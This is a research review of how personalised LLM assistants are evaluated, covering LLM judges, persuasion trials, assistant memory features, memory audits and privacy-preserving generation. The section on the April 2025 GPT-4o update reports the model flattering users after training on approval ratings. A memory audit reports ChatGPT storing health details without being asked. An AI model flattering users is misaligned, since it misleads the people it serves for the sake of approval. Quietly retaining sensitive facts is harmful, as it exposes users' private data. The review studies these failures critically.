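All five judges rated personalised answers more highly than people did. Llama's scores correlated best with the human raters' scores but were also the most inflated, so a judge can rank answers relatively well and still exaggerate how much personalisation helps.

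A correlation of 0.376 may look respectable, given that the raters' scores correlated with one another at only 0.325. But the judges' scores are compared with an average of three raters, which is less noisy than any one of them. If single raters correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three raters and r at 0.325, the reliability of their average rating is 0.59. A judge that captured exactly what the raters had in common would correlate with that average at about 0.77, the square root of the reliability. The best LLM judge reached about half that correlation.

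Averaging ratings from more people makes them more reliable. In *Puda* (2026), a study of personal data for AI assistants, eight people rated personalised output. The reliability of a single rater was between 0.33 and 0.47, while the reliability of the eight-person average was between 0.80 and 0.88. But a reliable average can still be a poor standard for personalisation, because it hides differences between people, just as a single reward model for all users does.

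The scores are inflated partly because some judge models give higher scores to answers that look personal. Zhang and colleagues compared answers that openly mentioned a user's attribute ("Given your interest in machine learning...") with answers that didn't. Human raters scored the two kinds almost the same. Several open models scored the answers with open mentions higher, while Claude scored them 0.39 points lower. The models that mentioned attributes most often in their own answers also tended to favour such mentions most when scoring, but this pattern is tentative because it rests on only five models.

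*APM* (2026) demonstrates the problem more directly by instructing Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, while giving it no information about the user. On one measure, the judge's personalisation score rose by 369%. Without this instruction, the model still scored 16% to 30% higher than a much smaller one, although neither had any information about the user. A judge's personalisation score can therefore reflect general quality or a familiar tone, and a test needs a control with no user data to rule these out.

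### Rating for a profile and rating for oneself

Other studies report much better agreement between LLM judges and people. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) used language models to write user profiles from posts on the social network Bluesky. Nine computer science graduate students read a profile and a request, then picked the more personalised and useful of two answers. Across 419 judgements, the LLM judge's choice matched the students' majority choice 90% of the time.

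The students and the judge both assessed whether an answer suited a written profile. Such a test can show that a judge reads a profile much as people do, but it can't reveal mistakes in the profile, because every assessment assumes the profile is correct.

In the dinner example, the students and the judge would both choose a terse recipe for a profile that says "prefers short answers". They would agree perfectly even if that guess about the user was wrong.

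The two kinds of error also add up. Suppose that a profile points to the answer the user really prefers 70% of the time, and that a judge reads the profile correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and there are two answers to choose from, the judge picks the user's favourite in

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of cases. The 70% is invented, but none of the agreement figures from profile-based tests would reveal the real value.

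Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, found similar agreement between LLM judges and six graduate students, who compared answers to coding problems on behalf of invented personas such as a beginner. The judges and students agreed 89% of the time on the original problems. They agreed less often on versions rewritten to suit the persona, a result the paper calls inconclusive. The sample had only 32 comparisons. It included only comparisons on which at least two LLM judges agreed, so the 89% probably overstates the agreement between judges and students.

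| Study | Who rated | Whose preferences | How well LLM judges matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Nine graduate students | Profiles written from Bluesky posts | 90% agreement |
| *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) | Two annotators | Stored preferences, under the judge's own guidelines | Weighted kappa 0.87 |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Six graduate students | Invented personas | 89% agreement on original problems |
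| Zhang and colleagues | Three paid raters | Attributes of WildChat users | Correlation of 0.38 at best |
| Balepur and colleagues | 21 researchers | Their own | No better than guessing the most common rating |

The choice of raters can't explain the whole pattern, because Zhang and colleagues' raters were strangers too. Their comparisons were probably harder, since they judged small differences between answers from the same model. Li and colleagues included answers from before and after fine-tuning that had raised one model's average score from 5.6 to 7.3 out of 10. When one answer is plainly better, people and judges can agree without paying much attention to the profile.

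### Researchers rating their own reports

The last row of the table comes from the clearest study of people rating for themselves. Balepur and colleagues built MyScholarQA, an assistant that searches scientific papers and writes reports. It infers a profile of the user from papers they pick and suggests actions for each question, such as adding a section on metrics. Users can edit the profile and the actions, and the assistant then writes the report following the actions they approve.

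The system first did well in offline tests with synthetic users. About 97% of the statements in its profiles were consistent with the papers they cited. Shown a user's profile, LLM judges rated personalised actions above generic ones more than 90% of the time. In a small early trial, five real users had liked personalised and generic actions about equally, at around 60% each, but all five preferred personalised reports to generic ones.

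For the main study, 21 computer science researchers each brought five papers and three questions of their own to a 90-minute interview. They were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, actions and reports. From the participants' 1,044 judgements, Balepur and colleagues identified nine common errors that the offline measures had missed.

| Output | Error | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
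| Profile | Applies a point from some papers to all the user's work | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Action | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Action | Drifts away from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of the requested action | 22.8% |

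Errors in profiles could pass an accuracy check because participants could pick papers that inspired them or that they wished they had written. A statement could therefore describe the papers correctly but be wrong about the participant. Other complaints were even harder to detect offline. Some statements were accurate but unimportant, and some participants rejected an action because they doubted the system could carry it out.

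Balepur and colleagues then checked whether LLM judges could have caught the errors. Each test set combined outputs that a participant had disliked with twice as many that the same participant had liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. Four judges received the same material as the participant, along with a definition of the error and six examples. None was significantly more accurate than always guessing "liked". A judge could fail this test despite having some ability to tell disliked outputs from liked ones, if it also flagged too many of the liked ones, but it would not be accurate enough to replace the participants.

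The 73% figure is harder to interpret than the list of errors. The interviews included no generic reports for comparison, so nobody knows how satisfied the same people would have been with them. Participants had also corrected their profiles before asking a question, a step most products don't require.

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a much larger survey that did include a comparison. Thousands of American users of a video platform judged descriptions of their own viewing. More than 80% said that a description written by a language model summarised their history very or extremely closely. When users compared such descriptions with topics from an older method, 57% preferred the model's version and 20% rated the two equally. People evidently recognise themselves in these summaries, but they judged only the descriptions, so the survey doesn't show that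 the recommendations improved.

### The range behind an average gain

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) combined self-rating with a proper baseline. They asked 307 smartphone users to describe in their own words how they felt about sharing personal information, and then to decide whether to let various apps use their camera, contacts, location and so on. GPT-4o made the same decisions twice, once without the user's description and once with it.

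Personalisation raised the model's agreement with participants' own decisions by an average of 4.02 percentage points, or roughly two of the 48 or so decisions each person made. For individual participants, the change ranged from a gain of 54.55 points to a loss of 33.33 points, with the loss equal to about 16 decisions. People with strong views on privacy benefited most, which makes sense because the unpersonalised model already suited people with typical views. A loss was more likely when a description was poor or didn't match the person's choices.

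The variation between users is a reason to test the personalised model on a few of each user's own decisions before switching it on, and to leave it off where it does worse. A company that looked only at the average would have seen a modest success and switched it on for everyone.

Participants also reviewed some of GPT-4o's personalised decisions and the reasons it gave for them. In the 611 cases where participants and the model had disagreed about whether to grant access, participants accepted the model's choice 48.61% of the time and rejected it 42.06% of the time. They accepted it more often when the model denied access they had allowed (60%) than when it allowed access they had denied (27%).

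So a person's first choice isn't always the right target, even when they are rating for themselves. Some participants had probably missed that an app had no need for their contacts. But they saw the model's argument before they answered, and a fluent argument can change someone's mind without improving the decision. The study can't fully separate better decisions from mere persuasion, although the model's choice was often safer for some clear-cut requests, such as an app asking for data unrelated to its purpose.

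### Trials of tailored persuasion

Randomised trials of persuasion measure how tailoring a message affects its reader, usually by comparing it with an untailored message. These trials can show whether giving a language model facts about a reader makes it more persuasive, though a more persuasive message isn't necessarily more helpful.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a social or political question online for about ten minutes. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table shows the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate, relative to debating a human who did not have this information.

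| Opponent | Facts about the participant | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The headline result of 81.2% combines the effect of debating GPT-4 with the effect of tailoring. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of tailoring, an increase of about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219). The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Sixteen months later, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The trial is therefore compatible with both no benefit from tailoring and a large one.

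In a far bigger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about political issues and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The study tested three kinds of personalisation. The simplest put the participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt. The others used this information and nine further facts to fine-tune the model or to train a reward model that picked the most persuasive reply.

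Personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. By comparison, models given a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.29 points. Personalisation therefore had a real but small effect, even though the models had information about why each participant held their view.

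Other experiments disagree about whether tailoring helps at all. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to people's demographic attributes, however many attributes the model used. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) emphasise that their result covers only one model and one way of prompting, and may be a lower bound. By contrast, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages matched to psychological traits such as personality influenced attitudes and intentions in marketing, health and politics. Psychological traits may be more useful to a writer than age or ethnicity. Tailoring may also help unusually little in politics, because the best argument for a policy could be much the same for everybody.

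The size of such effects may also depend on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to concentrate on facts. In experiments with 19,145 people, the instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models substantially less so. The study didn't test personalisation, but if a technique can help one model and hurt another, the 0.43-point effect may not hold for later models.

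Some persuasion research also bears on the rating studies. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it and how empathetic it seemed, but did not consistently change whether they donated to charity. People's opinion of an assistant is therefore an unreliable guide to what it leads them to do.

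### Small samples and short exposure

If the benefit of tailoring is usually small, most of these studies were too small to measure it. Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of participants to estimate it to within a quarter of a point. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, and their results were compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the odds. Interviews with 21 people can reveal that profiles misuse technical terms, but they can't establish whether personalised reports are 5% more useful than generic ones.

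The participants also had little time with the systems. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the permission study took about half an hour. A single session is too short for a profile to become outdated or for references to the same hobby to become repetitive. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. That was the effect of the whole conversation, so it doesn't show whether the effect of personalisation lasted.

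Novelty could make a system seem more or less useful in a first session than it would later. Several researchers who tried MyScholarQA were pleasantly surprised by how much it had inferred from five papers, and that pleasure may fade once the profile is familiar. But one participant avoided the more complex actions until the system had handled the basics well, so a single session may also have understated how useful it could become.

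Longer trials are starting to appear. *Tailored to you* (2026) studies people using personalised models over time and describes an earlier trial that varied whether an AI could draw on previous chats. Access to those chats had no measurable effect on how much people enjoyed the AI or on their social and emotional health, but it made them more inclined to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool and to think that AI in general is conscious.

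## Evidence from assistants and services in use

Memory features have reached far more people than any trial of personalisation. OpenAI alone runs ChatGPT's memory for hundreds of millions of users, some of whom have used it for years. Companies explain fairly openly what their assistants store but have published very little about whether memory makes users better off.

### What the assistants store

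The first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, saved separate facts during a conversation, usually after a cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, these notes tended to become outdated. OpenAI now relies on a background process, which it calls dreaming, to review past chats and write a general account of the user. The process also revises what it wrote earlier, so that after July the trip is recorded as past and ChatGPT should stop suggesting restaurants in Singapore.

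Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Claude's older memory was a single profile summary, which the system rewrote every 24 hours and supplied to each new conversation outside a project. The current version saves separate topics during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can take it into account. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their old chats, which is ordinary retrieval augmentation. OpenAI reports that its newer design beat its older ones in internal tests, while Anthropic's help page gives no results. The benchmarks with simulated users suggest that neither design is best for every kind of history.

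Gemini can draw on the widest range of data. It can use past chats, saved instructions and, if the user connects them, Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, explains that one person's emails and photos often exceed Gemini's window of a million tokens by orders of magnitude, so the system runs searches and puts only the relevant pieces in the prompt. For a request about restaurants near a hotel, it might search recent emails for the hotel booking and then look for past restaurant reservations. ChatGPT looks for personal context only when this is likely to improve the answer, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. None of these pages gives the exact text that the model receives.

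The companies treat sensitive information differently. OpenAI warns users that it can appear in ChatGPT's memory if they share it. Claude does not store topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user opts in, and it never stores some details, such as government ID numbers and criminal history. This default protects people who mention an illness once and forget about it, but Claude might well not save the most useful memory in the dinner example, the nut allergy, because it is a fact about health. The first time the default stops Claude from saving something, users see a notice with an option to change the setting.

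Venkatachary also lists known failures of Gemini's personalisation. Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them. It may suggest heavy metal concerts to someone who bought tickets to one for a brother, much as a recommender confuses people who share an account. It may also suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. Researchers found these errors in their own tests, but Google gives no figures for how often they happen.

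### Viewing, deleting and moving a profile

Each of the three assistants lets users see some of the information it stores. The table summarises the controls as of late 2026, though some depend on the user's country and plan.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can view | A summary that omits some details, and sources under some answers | Every stored topic, and links to the past chats an answer cites | Saved information, sources under some answers and, for some users, a memory summary |
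| What can remain after deleting a chat | Saved memories made from it | Memory entries made from it | The same information in a connected app |
| Ways to bring in memory from elsewhere | None described | Pasted text | Pasted text or an archive of past chats |

Gemini's memory summary is the newest of these controls. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in November that it was reaching adult subscribers in the United States. Before that, users could edit the facts they had asked Gemini to save (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*), but they had no such overview of what it had drawn from their chats.

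Fully removing a fact from an assistant can take several steps. ChatGPT users may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up and any file that contains it, then disconnect any app that holds it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up. Gemini users must both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because Google says the system could otherwise find the information again in whichever one remained. Claude's older memory dropped information when the user deleted the chat it came from, but the current version keeps the entry until the user deletes that too.

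Users mostly have to copy and paste to move memories between services. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that users give to their old assistant to get a list of everything it has stored. They then paste the list into Claude, which extracts separate entries from it. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. The prompt also includes an instruction to confirm that the list is complete, but a model can easily be wrong about that.

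Gemini uses the same method, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, and also accepts archives of old chats of up to 5 GB. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models. The page excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces the import tools for the UK.

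European law gives people rights to see, correct, erase and move their personal data. The right to move data covers what a person has provided, and regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from it. Many entries in an assistant's memory are inferences, so a user could take their chats to another service but might have no legal right to take the profile that the first service derived from those chats.

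### What ChatGPT had stored about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) is an outside study of ChatGPT's older memory. It used records donated by 80 people, who had exercised their right to obtain them from OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The records contained 2,050 memory entries. The table gives the main results and what each one measured.

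| Finding | Share | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT created the memory unprompted | 96% of entries | The user's preceding message had no phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory" |
| The memory contains personal data | 28% of entries | GPT-4o's labels, based on the GDPR's definitions |
| The memory contains psychological information | 52% of entries | GPT-4o's labels for wishes, beliefs, feelings and other mental states |
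| The memory is grounded in what the user wrote | 84% | Average overlap between the words of an entry and the user's history |

The 96% is probably close to the truth for these users. Only 84 entries, from 25 participants, followed an explicit request. The paper lists only English search terms, although almost half of the people with memories wrote mainly in other languages, so it may have missed some requests. But a memory saved without a request isn't necessarily unwanted. OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT could save useful details without being asked, and someone who mentions being vegetarian may be glad not to have to repeat it.

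The figure of 28% is less reliable. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74%. The legal definition of personal data is also broader than the figure suggests. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so a note that somebody likes Nirvana is arguably personal data if it is stored in that person's account. The results for the GDPR's special categories, such as health or religion, are more informative. About 7% of entries contained such data, and 35% of participants had health information in their memory. OpenAI had stated in its documentation that ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive information proactively.

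Most of the entries classed as psychological information were probably less intimate than that label suggests. Of the entries in this group, 73% recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14%, or about 7% of all entries, recorded emotions. Some of these were very personal, such as the paper's example of a user who had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

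Dash and colleagues measured what share of a memory's words also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. The overlap was 47% for the message that triggered the memory, 63% for the whole conversation and 84% for the full history. The last figure measures shared wording, so it does not mean that 84% of the memories were accurate. Some of the increase is automatic, because a longer history contains more words. Including earlier memories also means that one mistaken memory can make a later mistake look supported.

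An LLM judge given the full history provided a better test. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the entries and mostly agreed with the judge. One weakly supported entry was that a user liked Nirvana, when the person had only asked for similar bands. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the entries were true.

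### What the sample can support

Dash and colleagues used Prolific to recruit people who said they used ChatGPT regularly and had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly three-quarters were men, two-thirds were under 35, and almost all lived in Europe or the United States. Participants also had to be willing to share their private chats, which presumably deterred people with more to hide. The study may therefore understate how much sensitive information ChatGPT stores about its users in general, but it may also overstate it, because heavy users have had more opportunities to reveal something.

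The 2,050 entries came from 65 people, an average of about 32 each. Entries from the same person tend to be similar, so they provide much less information than 2,050 independent observations would. The sample is large enough to show that the older system usually acted without being asked and that it stored health information about a substantial minority of these users, but it can't give a precise rate for all ChatGPT users.

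The result on unprompted memories holds up elsewhere. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They looked for explicit requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for spelling mistakes, and found none in just over 95% of the entries.

The study's figures on health need more caution. It reports health information in 41% of memory entries and 21% of conversations, but most of those memory entries recorded only details like age, gender or occupation, so the difference is weak evidence that ChatGPT picked out health facts to keep. By the study's scale of privacy risk, memory contained health information about as often as the chats did. 18% of memory entries and 21% of conversations scored above the minimum, and about 3.6% of each were high-risk.

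A stored entry can still do more harm than a chat, because it can affect later answers on other subjects. It can also make a passing symptom look like a lasting trait, because it may lack the date and context that a chat has. In one example, which the researchers had altered to protect the user's identity, the memory recorded a persistent dry cough and a low evening fever.

Both studies cover the older list of saved memories. OpenAI now builds memory from past chats in the background, so users presumably don't ask for most of what is remembered. It is now more useful to ask whether people recognise themselves in these memories and can correct them.

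### Live tests of personalised text

Companies have published many live tests of item recommendations but very few of personalised text. One test of personalised text comes from Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, which rewrites the titles of search advertisements for different audiences. *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which uses three language models. The first turns each advertisement into a vector, the second combines the advertisements a person has clicked on into a user vector, and the third writes a title from the user vector, the original title and the product's selling points. A title might call a product a must-have for office workers.

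Douyin had no examples of personalised titles to train on, because advertisers usually write one title that lists as many selling points as possible. Chen and colleagues had a language model summarise each user's interests, choose the selling points that matched those interests and write a title. Another step removed any title that contained invented facts about the product.

Writing a separate title for every pair of user and advertisement would take far too much computation. The system therefore groups users with similar vectors, predicts which groups an advertisement suits, and writes titles only for those groups. The number of groups depends on the available computing power. If 300 million users were split evenly into 256 groups, each group would contain more than a million people. Fitting titles to groups is closer to the persona level of personalisation than to the user level.

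In an A/B test, the titles raised an advertising measure that the company calls Adss by 0.476%, which may be worth a lot on a platform of this size. The gain may not be due to personalisation, since a clearer title might attract more people whatever their interests. Checking this would require comparing these titles with ones that the same model had rewritten for everybody. The advertising measure also doesn't measure whether people were happier with what they bought.

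No A/B test of assistant memory appears to have been published. OpenAI describes internal evaluations of three versions of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, 2025 and 2026. The evaluations check whether the model uses relevant facts, follows preferences such as a vegetarian diet, and takes account of the passage of time. The 2026 version did best on all three criteria. But, like the benchmarks with simulated users, these tests can't show whether people were more satisfied or got more done. The closest published evidence is the earlier trial, in which access to past chats had no measurable effect on how much people enjoyed the AI.

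The companies could run such a test fairly easily, because they can already switch memory off for a single chat. Gemini also lets users regenerate a personalised answer without personalisation, so they can compare the two. Records of which version users preferred would be useful, although people probably use this option mostly when the personalised answer has annoyed them. A randomised comparison would avoid that bias.

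Choosing what to measure would be harder. Retention, Netflix's preferred measure, would be a poor guide, because memory itself makes an assistant more difficult to leave, since a new service would have to learn everything again. People might stay longer because the assistant had become more helpful, or just because they didn't want to start over. Google, in promoting its import tools, likewise notes that starting again with an unfamiliar assistant can feel daunting.

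### When approval became a training signal

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. User approval had influenced the update's training, and the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

OpenAI's update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

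The tests before release had not prevented this. Offline evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the checks that decided a release tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests' measure of success shared a weakness with the training signal, because both reflected what people liked at the time.

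OpenAI was more tentative about memory. It had seen cases in which the assistant's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. This fits the mixed results of the later study of American students' chat histories.

The case resembles an engagement-driven recommender because a thumbs-up, like a click, records an immediate reaction, and a system trained on it learns to produce more of whatever gets that reaction. Like a recommender's log, the ratings don't show how people would have judged a more critical answer, or whether they were glad of the praise a week later.

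OpenAI did not, however, fit the update to individual users. The ratings changed one model that everybody shared, including people who dislike flattery, whereas a recommender would have learned to flatter only those who responded to it. The fault in GPT-4o became obvious within days partly because so many people encountered the same behaviour. Separate reward models could make the problem harder to notice, because the people who received the most flattery would be those least likely to complain.

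Meta has used similar signals deliberately, in chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, aimed to increase how many people used these chatbots and how much they used them. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new models beat the baseline, and the largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. As with OpenAI's update, the training was not fitted to each user. The reward models received the character's description and the current conversation but no separate user profile.

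Meta was cautious about using people's reactions, however. It tried several signals, including heart and thumbs-up emojis and whether the user replied within ten minutes, but found them noisy even after extensive filtering. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. Of the user signals, Meta used only the predicted chances of a reply and of a thumbs-up, to help select training examples. It also filtered the annotators' comparisons so that the reward model would not learn to prefer longer answers or more emojis. These precautions may reduce the risk of rewarding something superficial, but the goal is still engagement, and higher engagement is as ambiguous here as longer viewing is for a recommender.

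### Keeping the profile private

An assistant that runs on a company's servers normally has to send personal information to those servers. Users can send less by turning memory off or using a temporary chat, but then they lose the personalisation. Settings that limit training address a different risk, which is that the company will train its models on personal information. Google does not train Gemini directly on people's Gmail inboxes or photo libraries, but it does train on prompts, answers, and the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to produce those answers.

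Another approach is to remove personal information from a request before sending it. Dash and colleagues trained models to do this, for example by turning a statement that the user really needs to quit smoking cannabis into a general question about strategies for quitting. They tested the tool on about 36 requests that had led ChatGPT to store something. GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the rewritten versions revealed less about the user, and the researchers considered 87% to 91% of them as useful as the originals. The test was small and measured only whether the answer to that request remained useful. The rewritten requests give an assistant nothing to remember, so the user also loses any help a profile would have provided later.

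Salemi (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, tries to keep the benefit by storing the profile on the user's own device. A small model on the device can search the profile, while a large model on the server sees only the request. In this method, called P³, the two models write the answer together:

1. The large model drafts the next few tokens without any information about the user.
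2. The small model retrieves relevant items from the profile and checks each token in turn. It accepts a token if P(token) ÷ P(most likely token) is above a set threshold, where both probabilities come from the small model.
3. At the first token that fails, the small model substitutes one of its own. If the substitute would identify the user, the server receives a placeholder instead.
4. The large model continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

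Suppose the user with the nut allergy asks for dinner ideas and the large model drafts "Try peanut noodles". The search on her device has found the allergy, so the small model gives "peanut" a probability of 0.02 and "chicken" 0.40, a ratio of 0.05. If the threshold is 0.1, the small model rejects "peanut" and might write "chicken" instead, and the large model continues with a chicken recipe. The server never receives the allergy note, but it sees the correction. One correction reveals little, though a company that saw the same one in dozens of chats could probably guess the reason.

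On LaMP-QA, the benchmark of personalised questions, P³ scored 7.4% to 9% higher on average than its baselines, the large model without a profile and the small model with one. It reached 90.3% to 95.7% of the score the large model achieved with full access to the profile. The small model generated only about 9% of the tokens. In simulated attacks that tried to link answers to users or infer facts about them, P³ leaked 1.5% to 3.5% more than sending the request alone.

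Keeping the profile on the device for privacy lowered scores by 4% to 10% relative to full access, which is a large loss compared with what personalisation adds. If the baseline scores 100, these results put P³ at about 108 and full access to the profile at about 116, so P³ lost roughly half of the gain. The exact share depends on the model and the dataset, but a developer should compare the loss with the gain from personalisation rather than with the total score.

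The alternatives also have drawbacks. Running everything on the device keeps the request private too, but limits the user to a small model. Disguising the profile before sending it is risky, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct the original. Salemi also points out that if a disguised profile still contains enough information to personalise answers, the company can run any query on it without the user's involvement. Encryption that lets a server compute on data it can't read would avoid this, but it can slow the computation more than a thousandfold, making it impractical for large language models.
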